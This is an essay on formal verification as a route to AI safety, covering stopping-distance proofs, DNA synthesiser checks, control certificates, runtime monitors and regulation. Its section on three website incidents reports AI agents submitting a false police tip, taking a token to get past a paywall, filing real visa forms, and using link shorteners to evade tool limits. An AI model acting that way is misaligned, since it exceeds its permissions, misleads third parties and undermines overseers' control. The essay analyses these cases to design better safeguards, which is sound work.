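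Higher speed, longer delay and lower friction each increase the stopping distance, so the verifier has to check only the worst combination. In that case, the car travels 7 metres before the brakes act and 16.7 metres afterwards, a total of 23.7 metres. A car with at least 24 metres of clear road is therefore guaranteed to stop in time for every speed, delay and friction in these ranges. The proof doesn't require exact measurements of the starting conditions, so Dickson's objection about data is much weaker here.

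If wet leaves reduce the friction coefficient to 0.3, the car needs 40.3 metres to stop. If it has only 24 metres, it hits the obstacle at about 35 km/h. The proof contains no mistake, but it relied on a friction value that was false for this road.

The engineers can protect against this by allowing for lower friction, but the car then has to keep more road clear in all conditions.

| Friction allowed by the model | Conditions this might cover | Worst-case stopping distance |
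|---|---|---|
| 0.7–0.8 | Dry roads | 21.3 m |
| 0.6–0.8 | Dry roads and many wet ones | 23.7 m |
| 0.3–0.8 | Wet leaves and some snow as well | 40.3 m |
| 0.1–0.8 | Ice as well | 107 m |

With the widest range of friction values, a car with 24 metres of clear road could go no faster than about 23 km/h, even on a dry summer day. If the model allowed zero friction, no speed above zero could be proved safe.

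Better information allows a narrower range that is still sound. For example, a car with a thermometer could rule out ice on a hot day. Records of past runs can also help. In a small test, *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) used them to put an upper limit on the risk of entering the nine unsafe cells of a 49-cell grid. The limit fell from 18.9% with 3,000 runs to 2.3% with 120,000. Because the researchers had built the grid, they could calculate the true risk, and it was within the limit for all 100 sets of records at each size tested. On a real road, nobody knows the true risk, and records from the summer can't be used to estimate the risk from ice.

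Ammann also points out that a model can leave out most of the detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation. The hardest thing to model was the soft rubber of the bat, but modelling it as three springs worked well enough for the robot to beat most people. However, nobody proved a limit on how far the springs' behaviour could differ from that of real rubber. The robot is evidence that simple models can be useful, but Ammann also needs them to be sound, because a safety proof requires it.

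Ranges are harder to justify when somebody is trying to push values outside them. Omohundro gives the example of steel beams. Engineers know their strength well, but the beams could fail unexpectedly if an enemy interfered with their manufacture. *Provably Safe AI* therefore proposes formal models of every engineering discipline, grounded in fundamental physics. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that models proved from physical laws would take an immense amount of computing. For the foreseeable future, a range such as 0.6 to 0.8 will come from tests on real roads, and the guarantee will depend on the quality of those tests.

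### What a DNA synthesiser has to refuse

The argument over DNA synthesis is partly about how much biology the proof would have to contain. Dickson took the proposal to be that a verifier would predict whether a given sequence could cause harm. He noted that a sequence could do this in several ways, such as by encoding a new virus or by being inserted directly into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Hatfield-Dodds understood the proposal the same way and said that such predictions would need quantum chemistry as well as biology that nobody knows yet. He said that about 40% of human RNA is still unidentified.

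In the version Omohundro defends, the machine only has to refuse sequences not on a biosafety board's approved list. The checker compares strings of letters, so the proof involves no biology. Engineers would still have to model the machine and how someone might tamper with it.

Both sides can find support in the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, which Omohundro co-wrote. One of its examples is the idea Dickson attacked, an AI that verifies, for each sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit, using a world model that relates molecular structure to disease. The paper also makes the more modest suggestion of synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

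Ammann has since described another version, which would check whether a virus could get into a human cell. The verifier would compare each protein the virus encodes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model what happens in a patch of membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres. If no pair lets the virus in, it can't infect anyone.

| What the machine refuses | What this would prevent | What it would miss |
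|---|---|---|
| Everything not on an approved list | Known and new pathogens, unless the board approves one | The board's mistakes |
| Everything on a list of known pathogens | Copies of those pathogens | New pathogens |
| Everything that might let a virus into human cells | New viruses that infect people | Harm by other routes, such as direct insertion with CRISPR |
| Everything that might be harmful | All of these | Nothing, but nobody knows how to do it |

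None of these protects against a synthesiser that doesn't have the check.

The approved list is the only version that both protects against new pathogens and looks feasible with present knowledge. It is also the most restrictive, because scientists who design a new sequence have to wait for the board. Ammann's version would allow more research, but it would block some useful gene therapies, which also have to enter cells. Ammann's version is a sound overapproximation only if the verifier never wrongly rules out an interaction between two proteins. An estimate that is usually right would not be enough, because a virus needs only one way into a cell. Ammann accepts that the whole plan is too hard at present.

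So Omohundro answers Dickson's objection about complexity, but he does it by giving the machine a much easier task. Dickson's other worry, that a buyer can't tell whether the machine matches its proof, applies to every version.

### Certificates for moving machines

Engineers can model a car, a drone or a heating system with equations for how its state changes. The system could follow infinitely many paths, so engineers look for a certificate, a function of the state that serves the same purpose as an invariant in a software proof.

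A barrier function certifies that a system stays safe. For the car, let d now be the distance to the obstacle and let a be the braking power that the engineers can count on, which is 0.6 × 9.8, or about 5.9 m/s². Ignoring the delay, a barrier function is:

B = d − v²/(2a)

Let B = d − v²/(2a), where d is the car's distance from the obstacle, v is its speed, and a is the minimum deceleration assumed under full braking. B is the clear road that would be left after a full stop at that deceleration. As long as B isn't negative, d isn't either, so the car has not passed the obstacle. When the car brakes fully, d shrinks at rate v, and v²/(2a) shrinks at least as fast, so B doesn't fall. A car that brakes fully before B drops below zero therefore never hits the obstacle, however it was driven before that. If wet leaves reduce the deceleration below a, v²/(2a) shrinks more slowly than d, so B can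 fall below zero.

In general, B has to be negative in every unsafe state. Wherever B is not negative, the controller also needs an available action for which

dB/dt ≥ −α(B),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. B may fall while it is large, but it has to stop falling by the time it reaches zero.

A Lyapunov function can be used to prove that a system settles at its target state. The function is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every path the system can take. For a cup of coffee cooling in a room, the coffee's temperature minus the room's is a Lyapunov function.

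When chance is involved, engineers can use a supermartingale, which has to fall only on average. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that starts 10 units from its target. At each step it moves 0.01 units forward with probability 3/4 or slips back the same distance with probability 1/4. Its distance from the target falls by 0.005 units per step on average, which is enough to prove that the robot will reach the target with probability 1.

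Certificates of this kind can also limit the chance that a system enters an unsafe region before reaching its target. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) uses a function V that is never negative, is at most 1 at the start and is at least λ in the unsafe region. V must fall on average by some fixed amount at each step until the system reaches its target or V exceeds λ. The chance that V reaches λ before the system reaches its target is then at most 1/λ. With λ = 100, the system reaches its target without entering the unsafe region at least 99% of the time.

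Finding the function by hand can be very hard, so researchers train a small neural network to serve as the function and use a verifier to search for states where it breaks the conditions. If the verifier finds one, they add it to the training data and retrain the network. In an example from *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020), an SMT solver rejected the first two networks and accepted the third. Nobody has to trust the training, because the verifier checks the result over the whole range of states.

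Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, divide the possible states into small regions and use straight-line bounds like CROWN's on the network and its slope. They verified a barrier function with about 66,000 parameters in 145 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer. A smaller one took 1.7 seconds, compared with 635 seconds for an SMT solver. Another small one took 36 minutes because they had to examine more than three million regions.

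The physical systems in this research are simple. One of Vertovec and colleagues' benchmarks is a pole balanced on a moving cart, which engineers usually describe with four variables. A drone takes about twelve, for its position, speed, tilt and rotation. If a verifier split each variable's range into 100 parts, the cart would have 100 million regions to check and the drone 10²⁴. Better ways of splitting the ranges avoid many of these regions. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports tests on six systems but acknowledges that checking can become intractable as the number of variables grows.

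All these proofs are about equations, and the equations for a cart leave out things like a worn wheel. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) applies learned certificates to digital circuit designs, which describe exactly what the engineers mean to build.

### Checking the model while the machine runs

The proof for Giacobbe and colleagues' robot holds only if the ground matches the model. If part of the route slopes and the robot slips there half the time, the remaining distance no longer falls on average and the proof doesn't apply. A few slips in a row could still be bad luck, so a monitor has to decide when there have been too many to be chance.

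Giacobbe and colleagues solve this with an imaginary bet. The monitor starts with one unit of money and bets at each step that the robot will slip, at odds that would be fair if the model were right. For example, one choice of stake multiplies the money by 1.375 after a slip and by 0.875 after a forward step. If the robot slips a quarter of the time, as the model predicts, the expected gain is zero. If it slips half the time, the money typically grows twentyfold in about 32 steps. The monitor raises an alarm when it has 20 units. If the model is right, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, however long the robot runs.

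The monitor has a guaranteed false-alarm rate, but it isn't guaranteed to detect a problem. In simulations of a building that lost 8% of its heating, the best version of the monitor detected the loss in all 50 runs, after a median of 3,043 observations. Versions that did not account for where in the range of states the problem occurred never detected it. When another controller lost 5% of its strength, every version detected the loss in fewer than half the runs, but all of them detected a 20% loss in every run.

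Monitoring would still be useful with a real guarantee, though Hatfield-Dodds thought it would be pointless, because it can detect when the proof no longer applies. The car in the braking example could use the proof to set a safe speed, estimate friction whenever it brakes gently, and slow down when the estimate drops below 0.6.

A monitor is useful only if it detects a problem while there is still time to act. Detecting the wet leaves during an emergency stop is too late. Ammann therefore suggests running the advanced controller only while a simpler backup could still bring the system to safety, and switching to the backup if it would lose that ability within two steps. The backup may depend on the same wrong value for friction, however. Dalrymple and colleagues deal with this by proving less about the backup from weaker assumptions. For example, the advanced controller might need friction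 of at least 0.6 to drive normally, while the backup needs only 0.2 to pull over slowly.

### Modelling human psychology

People are the hardest part of the world to model, and the AI that Ammann wants to contain might be able to exploit human psychology. Critics have asked what a sound overapproximation of psychology would look like.

A sound model of human behaviour could assume that any person may do anything, but it would be as useless as a model that assumes zero friction. The verifier could never approve a message, because any message might lead some reader to do something terrible. Even in the braking example, no moving car is provably safe if pedestrians may step out at any moment and at any distance.

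A useful model has to rule something out, such as a message of under 200 words that persuades more than 1% of people to reveal a password. Engineers can find the range for friction by testing tyres on the roads where the car will drive, but psychologists can test only messages that somebody has thought of. A capable AI could search for a message that works far better than any of those, and no known law limits how persuasive 200 words can be.

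Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and understandable. They also note that such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. People would then need a reason to trust it.

Large groups are sometimes easier to model than individuals. If each of a million households has a 10% chance of boiling a kettle in a given minute, about 100,000 will do so, and the number will almost never exceed 102,000. A model of an electricity grid can use this limit without predicting what any one household will do. The limit holds only if the households decide independently. When a popular television programme ends, far more than 102,000 may boil a kettle at once, and an AI that could message them all might cause the same surge.

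Ammann largely accepts these limits and would keep a dangerous AI away from people instead of predicting how they would react to it, which seems to be the only workable answer at present. It means that on manipulation, one of the threats he cares about most, Dickson is right that nobody can model the danger well enough to prove it absent.

### A demonstration that could change minds

A working example would be stronger evidence than further argument. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) aimed for a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow domain, but ARIA later dropped its plans for further projects in the physical world. The lock that Hatfield-Dodds and a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper bet on would be a small test of the same kind.

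A better test would be a fleet of delivery vehicles on public roads in one town. Beforehand, the team would publish its model with all the ranges, the specification and the proof, and state how many deliveries the fleet must make, compared with ordinary vehicles, to count as useful. For a year, paid outsiders would try to find conditions that the model doesn't allow for, such as an unusual road surface or a trick that fools a sensor. Independent observers would record how often conditions fell outside the model's ranges, whether the monitor detected this in time, and whether anyone was hurt.

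If the fleet did nearly as much work as ordinary vehicles, and the monitor caught every departure from the model in time to prevent harm, Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds should concede that useful guarantees about physical systems are possible. If the team could keep the model sound only by making the vehicles too slow to be useful, or if the outsiders kept finding dangerous conditions that the monitor missed, advocates should give up on open environments and keep to closed ones such as factories.

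A good result would be little evidence that biology or psychology can be modelled well enough. To test this for biology, virologists could submit sequences, under strict containment, to a checker like Ammann's. The virologists would know which sequences can infect human cells, but the checker's designers would not. If the checker approved even one infectious sequence, that would show its model was unsound. If it rejected all of them and still approved most harmless sequences, the sceptics would have to revise their view of what is too complex to model.

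## How much useful work and how much danger checking would cover

The more useful work and danger specifications can cover, the stronger the case for steering AI toward outputs that a machine can check. Specifications can fully cover some kinds of work and some dangers, partly cover others, and cannot cover the rest at all.

### Work with and without a specification

| Specification | Examples of work | What a valid proof guarantees |
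|---|---|---|
| Complete | Proving a stated theorem; making a program faster without changing its output | The result is what people asked for |
| Partial | Booking a trip; balancing a power grid; building a web shop | The result breaks none of the written rules, but may still be bad |
| None | Choosing a research topic; writing a speech; comforting a patient | Nothing |

Formal verification can cover only part of many jobs. A proof can guarantee that a web shop charges the price it displays, but not that customers will find the pages easy to use.

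Ammann lists dozens of fields where proofs might help, including processors, medical devices, waterworks, vaccine supply chains and hospital triage. In most of them, people could write only a partial specification. For scientific models, Ammann suggests checking consistency instead of correctness. For example, a proof could show that nobody disappears from an epidemic model when they move from "infected" to "recovered", even if the model's infection rate is wrong.

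A critic of Guaranteed Safe AI asked what fraction of economically valuable work its methods could cover, and nobody seems to have a good estimate. In *AI: Coding has a Compiler. Coworking has None*, Parekh (2026) says that coding "checks itself" and that the market for other office work is far larger. This overstates how well coding checks itself, because a compiler accepts many programs that do the wrong thing.

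An AI company could estimate the fraction by drawing 1,000 requests at random from its records and giving experts a day to write a specification for each. The people who made the requests would then say whether they'd accept any result that met the specification.

### The gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks

AI is currently best at work that a program can check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

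*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the evaluation organisation METR found a similar weakness. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding success. A program can check a mathematical answer at once, but learning whether a research direction was a good choice may take years.

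"Verifiable" is broader here than "formally specified". A coding task counts as verifiable if a program can test the result, even if nobody could write a full specification. Formal proofs would therefore not cover every task at which AI is strong.

Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, objects that AI can be worse at some tasks without improving slowly at them. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check, partly because skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others. He accepts that a few abilities, such as creative writing and a sense for good research questions, may be improving more slowly than average.

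The rejected papers and the useless tests show how good AI is now, so they don't refute Todd's claim about its rate of improvement. They also don't show that the gap is growing, which would require repeating the same tests over several years. If Todd is right, a growing share of what AI does well will have no specification, so a policy built on proofs will cover a smaller share each year.

A widening gap wouldn't make AI safe, because some dangerous tasks are easy to verify. An attempt to break into a computer either works or fails, so developers can train AI to do it much as they train it to prove theorems.

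### Dangers with and without a specification

Proofs cover attacks on software better than they cover other dangers. Engineers can specify that no outside message may make a program run the sender's commands, then prove that the program meets that requirement. A proof can also cover the software that protects a model's weights from theft, but it cannot prevent an employee from copying them for a bribe.

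Formal specifications can cover some unauthorised actions by AI agents, such as exceeding a spending limit. No specification exists for persuasion or deception, because nobody can model people well enough to say which messages are safe.

Hatfield-Dodds would welcome better software security, but says it is "not really an AI safety agenda", because a perfectly secure computer can still run an AI that deceives its users. He later clarified that security can be part of such an agenda.

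Other researchers replied that security helps with AI control, which means keeping an AI from doing harm even if its aims are bad, because an AI that can't break out of its computer has fewer ways to cause damage. Another researcher raised the risk of theft. If a company builds a powerful AI that does what its developers want, and they plan to use it to make the world safer, a hostile state that steals a copy can use it to defeat that plan. This researcher thought the leading companies were nowhere near able to stop a determined state.

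Anyone who favours gatekeepers should accept the argument about theft, because a thief can run the stolen model without one. Formally verified software would make some kinds of theft harder, so it supports other safety measures even though it doesn't make the AI itself safer. Hatfield-Dodds is still right that money spent on it does little about persuasion.

### Three incidents on real websites

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described actions Claude took on real websites during tests and internal work. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. They are useful examples because we can work out which written rule would have blocked each action and what legitimate work that rule would also have blocked.

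In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it submitted a tip through a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. "I recall seeing someone matching the description," it wrote, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out sending forms. A gatekeeper that enforced them exactly might well have allowed the tip, depending on what counts as "destructive".

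This rule would have blocked it:

for every form f that the agent submits, the site that receives f is on an approved list.

But the rule would also stop the agent from booking an appointment or using many search boxes on any site that isn't on the list. Filling in forms was also an obvious example for the model to choose. The test could have used copies of websites, but somebody would have had to make them. A rule against false statements would fit the harm better, but no logical check can establish whether a witness saw someone.

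In the second case, Claude was collecting public data for a statistics project. The state of Georgia charges a fee for some vote counts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Confirms Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall to Access Vote Count Data* (2026), an old version of a state agency's website gave visitors an access token, a kind of digital pass. Without being asked to, Claude requested a token and got the counts for free.

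A rule that the agent may use only tokens supplied by its user would have blocked this. It would also break much ordinary browsing, because many websites give each visitor a token, for example to remember what is in a shopping basket. An exception for tokens that a site gives to every visitor would cover Georgia's token too. The rule would have to specify which data costs money, so somebody would have to keep a list of fees.

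The third case is the easiest to prevent. Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department after practice websites failed to load. A rule allowing agents to submit forms only to the practice sites would have blocked all 20 without interfering with the test, which didn't need the real site. A travel agency whose AI files real applications would need a different list of allowed sites.

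Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", which Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes as Claude working around a restriction when it can't complete a task. Persistence gets an agent past a gatekeeper only if the rules have a gap. But Claude also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. If a rule checks only the address an agent types, a short link can lead from an approved address to a forbidden page, so the rule has to cover the address the agent finally reaches.

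Assumptions that nobody questions can also be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. A proof that no attack could leave the simulation would have assumed there was no connection, so it would have been valid without protecting anyone.

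None of the three rules requires an AI to prove anything, because a short program can check whether a website or token is on a list. A proof would help more with the surrounding software, where it could show that every request goes through the check and that no redirect avoids it.

Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. This prevents such incidents during evaluations, but it also stops every evaluation that needs the live web. Bot Mutiny also reports that the company built tools that blocked all the described cases in its tests. A harder test would use incidents the engineers hadn't seen and count how many legitimate tasks the tools also blocked.

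### AI that answers only formal problems

Some advocates would avoid most of these difficulties by limiting powerful AI to problems with a formal specification. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says that controllable AI tools could do much of what people want, including curing cancer and travelling to the stars, if developers took the time to work out how. Omohundro goes further and says that an AI that accepts only formal specifications and returns solutions with proofs would do just as well for any problem people want solved.

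Omohundro's claim is too strong, because much of what people want has no formal specification. Curing cancer is not a formal problem, although parts of it are, such as finding a molecule whose calculated shape fits a given protein. People would have to choose those parts and do the rest themselves.

The work that people keep limits how much they gain. If a fraction s of the time a project takes goes on formal problems, and AI reduces that time to zero, the project gets faster by a factor of:

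1 / (1 − s)

The project takes half as long if s is 50% and a tenth as long if s is 90%. An unrestricted AI that could also do the remaining work might speed the project up much more.

The restriction matters less where something else limits the speed of progress. Kapoor and colleagues point out that clinical trials take years, however quickly AI finds new drugs. Suppose the trials for a drug take eight years, and an unrestricted AI finds the drug in six months while a restricted one needs a year. The restriction increases the total time by about 6%, from eight and a half years to nine. That delay may be acceptable for the sake of safety. But Kapoor and colleagues also want to make trials faster, and the delay would matter more if trials were shorter.

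Hatfield-Dodds objects that restricted AI is uncompetitive. A company that sold only proved results would lose every customer who wanted a speech or a business plan, unless its competitors accepted the same limit. Ammann thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

His other objection is that such an AI is easy to turn into an agent. Requiring a formal specification makes this harder, since the user must describe the goal and the surroundings mathematically. But a user with a rough model could still do it, and the proof would show only that each action was right according to that model.

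Some harmful requests can be stated as formal problems. A thief could give the AI a bank's program and ask for an input that makes the program pay out too much. The answer is easy to check, so an AI limited to formal problems might be especially good at finding it. Omohundro would reply that the bank should run software proved to have no such input. Until it does, somebody has to decide which formal problems the AI may solve.

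### Who decides what a specification permits

A family and the travel agency it hires can agree on a contract for the agency's AI, but an AI's actions often affect people who have agreed to nothing. The Philadelphia police, who received the false tip, had no say in the instructions that Anthropic gave Claude.

Ammann treats this as a research problem. One kind of specification in the ARIA thesis limits how much an AI's plan may add to the risk of harm, compared with doing nothing:

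P(harm | plan) − P(harm | doing nothing) ≤ ε

Somebody has to choose the limit ε, decide which harms count, and decide how to weigh one person's risk against another's. Nobody can work out mathematically which weighting is fair. Suppose an AI manages electricity for two towns of equal size and has two possible plans. Plan A gives each town a 1% chance of a blackout. Plan B gives one town a 0.1% chance and the other 1.5%, an average of 0.8%. If the specification limits the average to 0.9%, the AI may use only plan B. If it limits each town's risk to 1.2%, the AI may use only plan A.

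Ammann wants ways for the people affected to discuss which risks they accept, and bargaining methods that combine their preferences even when some are unknown. The aim is a specification close to what the public would endorse after reflection. Ammann also worries about whether people could still challenge and change the rules once institutions depend on them. This concern seems serious, because a gatekeeper enforces bad rules as strictly as good ones. If a town thinks its blackout limit is unfair, someone needs the power to change it, and the new limit needs new proofs.

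### Ways to steer AI development

Research funding is the gentlest way to encourage the use of proofs, because it makes them cheaper without forcing anyone to use them. ARIA's toolkit is open source or permissively licensed by default, and Ammann expects the most important applications to be ones that other people build after the programme ends. The funding will change little if nobody wants to pay for proofs even at the lower price.

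Governments can create demand for verified software by requiring proofs when they buy. A government buying control software for waterworks, for example, could require a proof that no message from outside can open a valve. This works only for what governments buy, because the buyer chooses the property and pays to have it proved. The buyer also has to know that the proof applies to the software it receives. If the code is secret, a zero-knowledge proof might let the seller show that a valid proof exists without revealing it. Ammann lists this among the methods that need more work.

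Liability makes developers pay for harm their products cause to others, which addresses Kleppmann's worry that users bear most of the cost of bugs. Developers can then choose whatever prevents harm at the lowest cost, including testing. But liability works only if victims can trace the harm. The Philadelphia police didn't know about the false tip until Anthropic told them in October, almost three months after Claude sent it.

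A legal requirement could apply to all developers, but it would have to state which property they must prove. If a law required only "a formal proof of correctness", a developer could choose a specification as weak as one that lets a sorting function return an empty list.

The main existing rules don't go this far. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, requires risk management, testing and documentation for high-risk systems, but not machine-checked proofs. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, calls for formal methods at its highest level, but it isn't specific to AI, and sellers usually aim for that level only when a customer demands it. After the visa incident, according to Cross, the White House's AI task force demanded that companies immediately disclose unauthorised actions by their agents, which means reporting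 harm after it happens.

A law could reasonably start with a narrow property that AI has already proved for real software, such as the absence of memory errors in widely used libraries that read untrusted files. Even those proofs cover only certain uses of each library on one kind of processor. A law that demanded proofs for all AI-written code would block much useful software, because nobody has written specifications for much of it.
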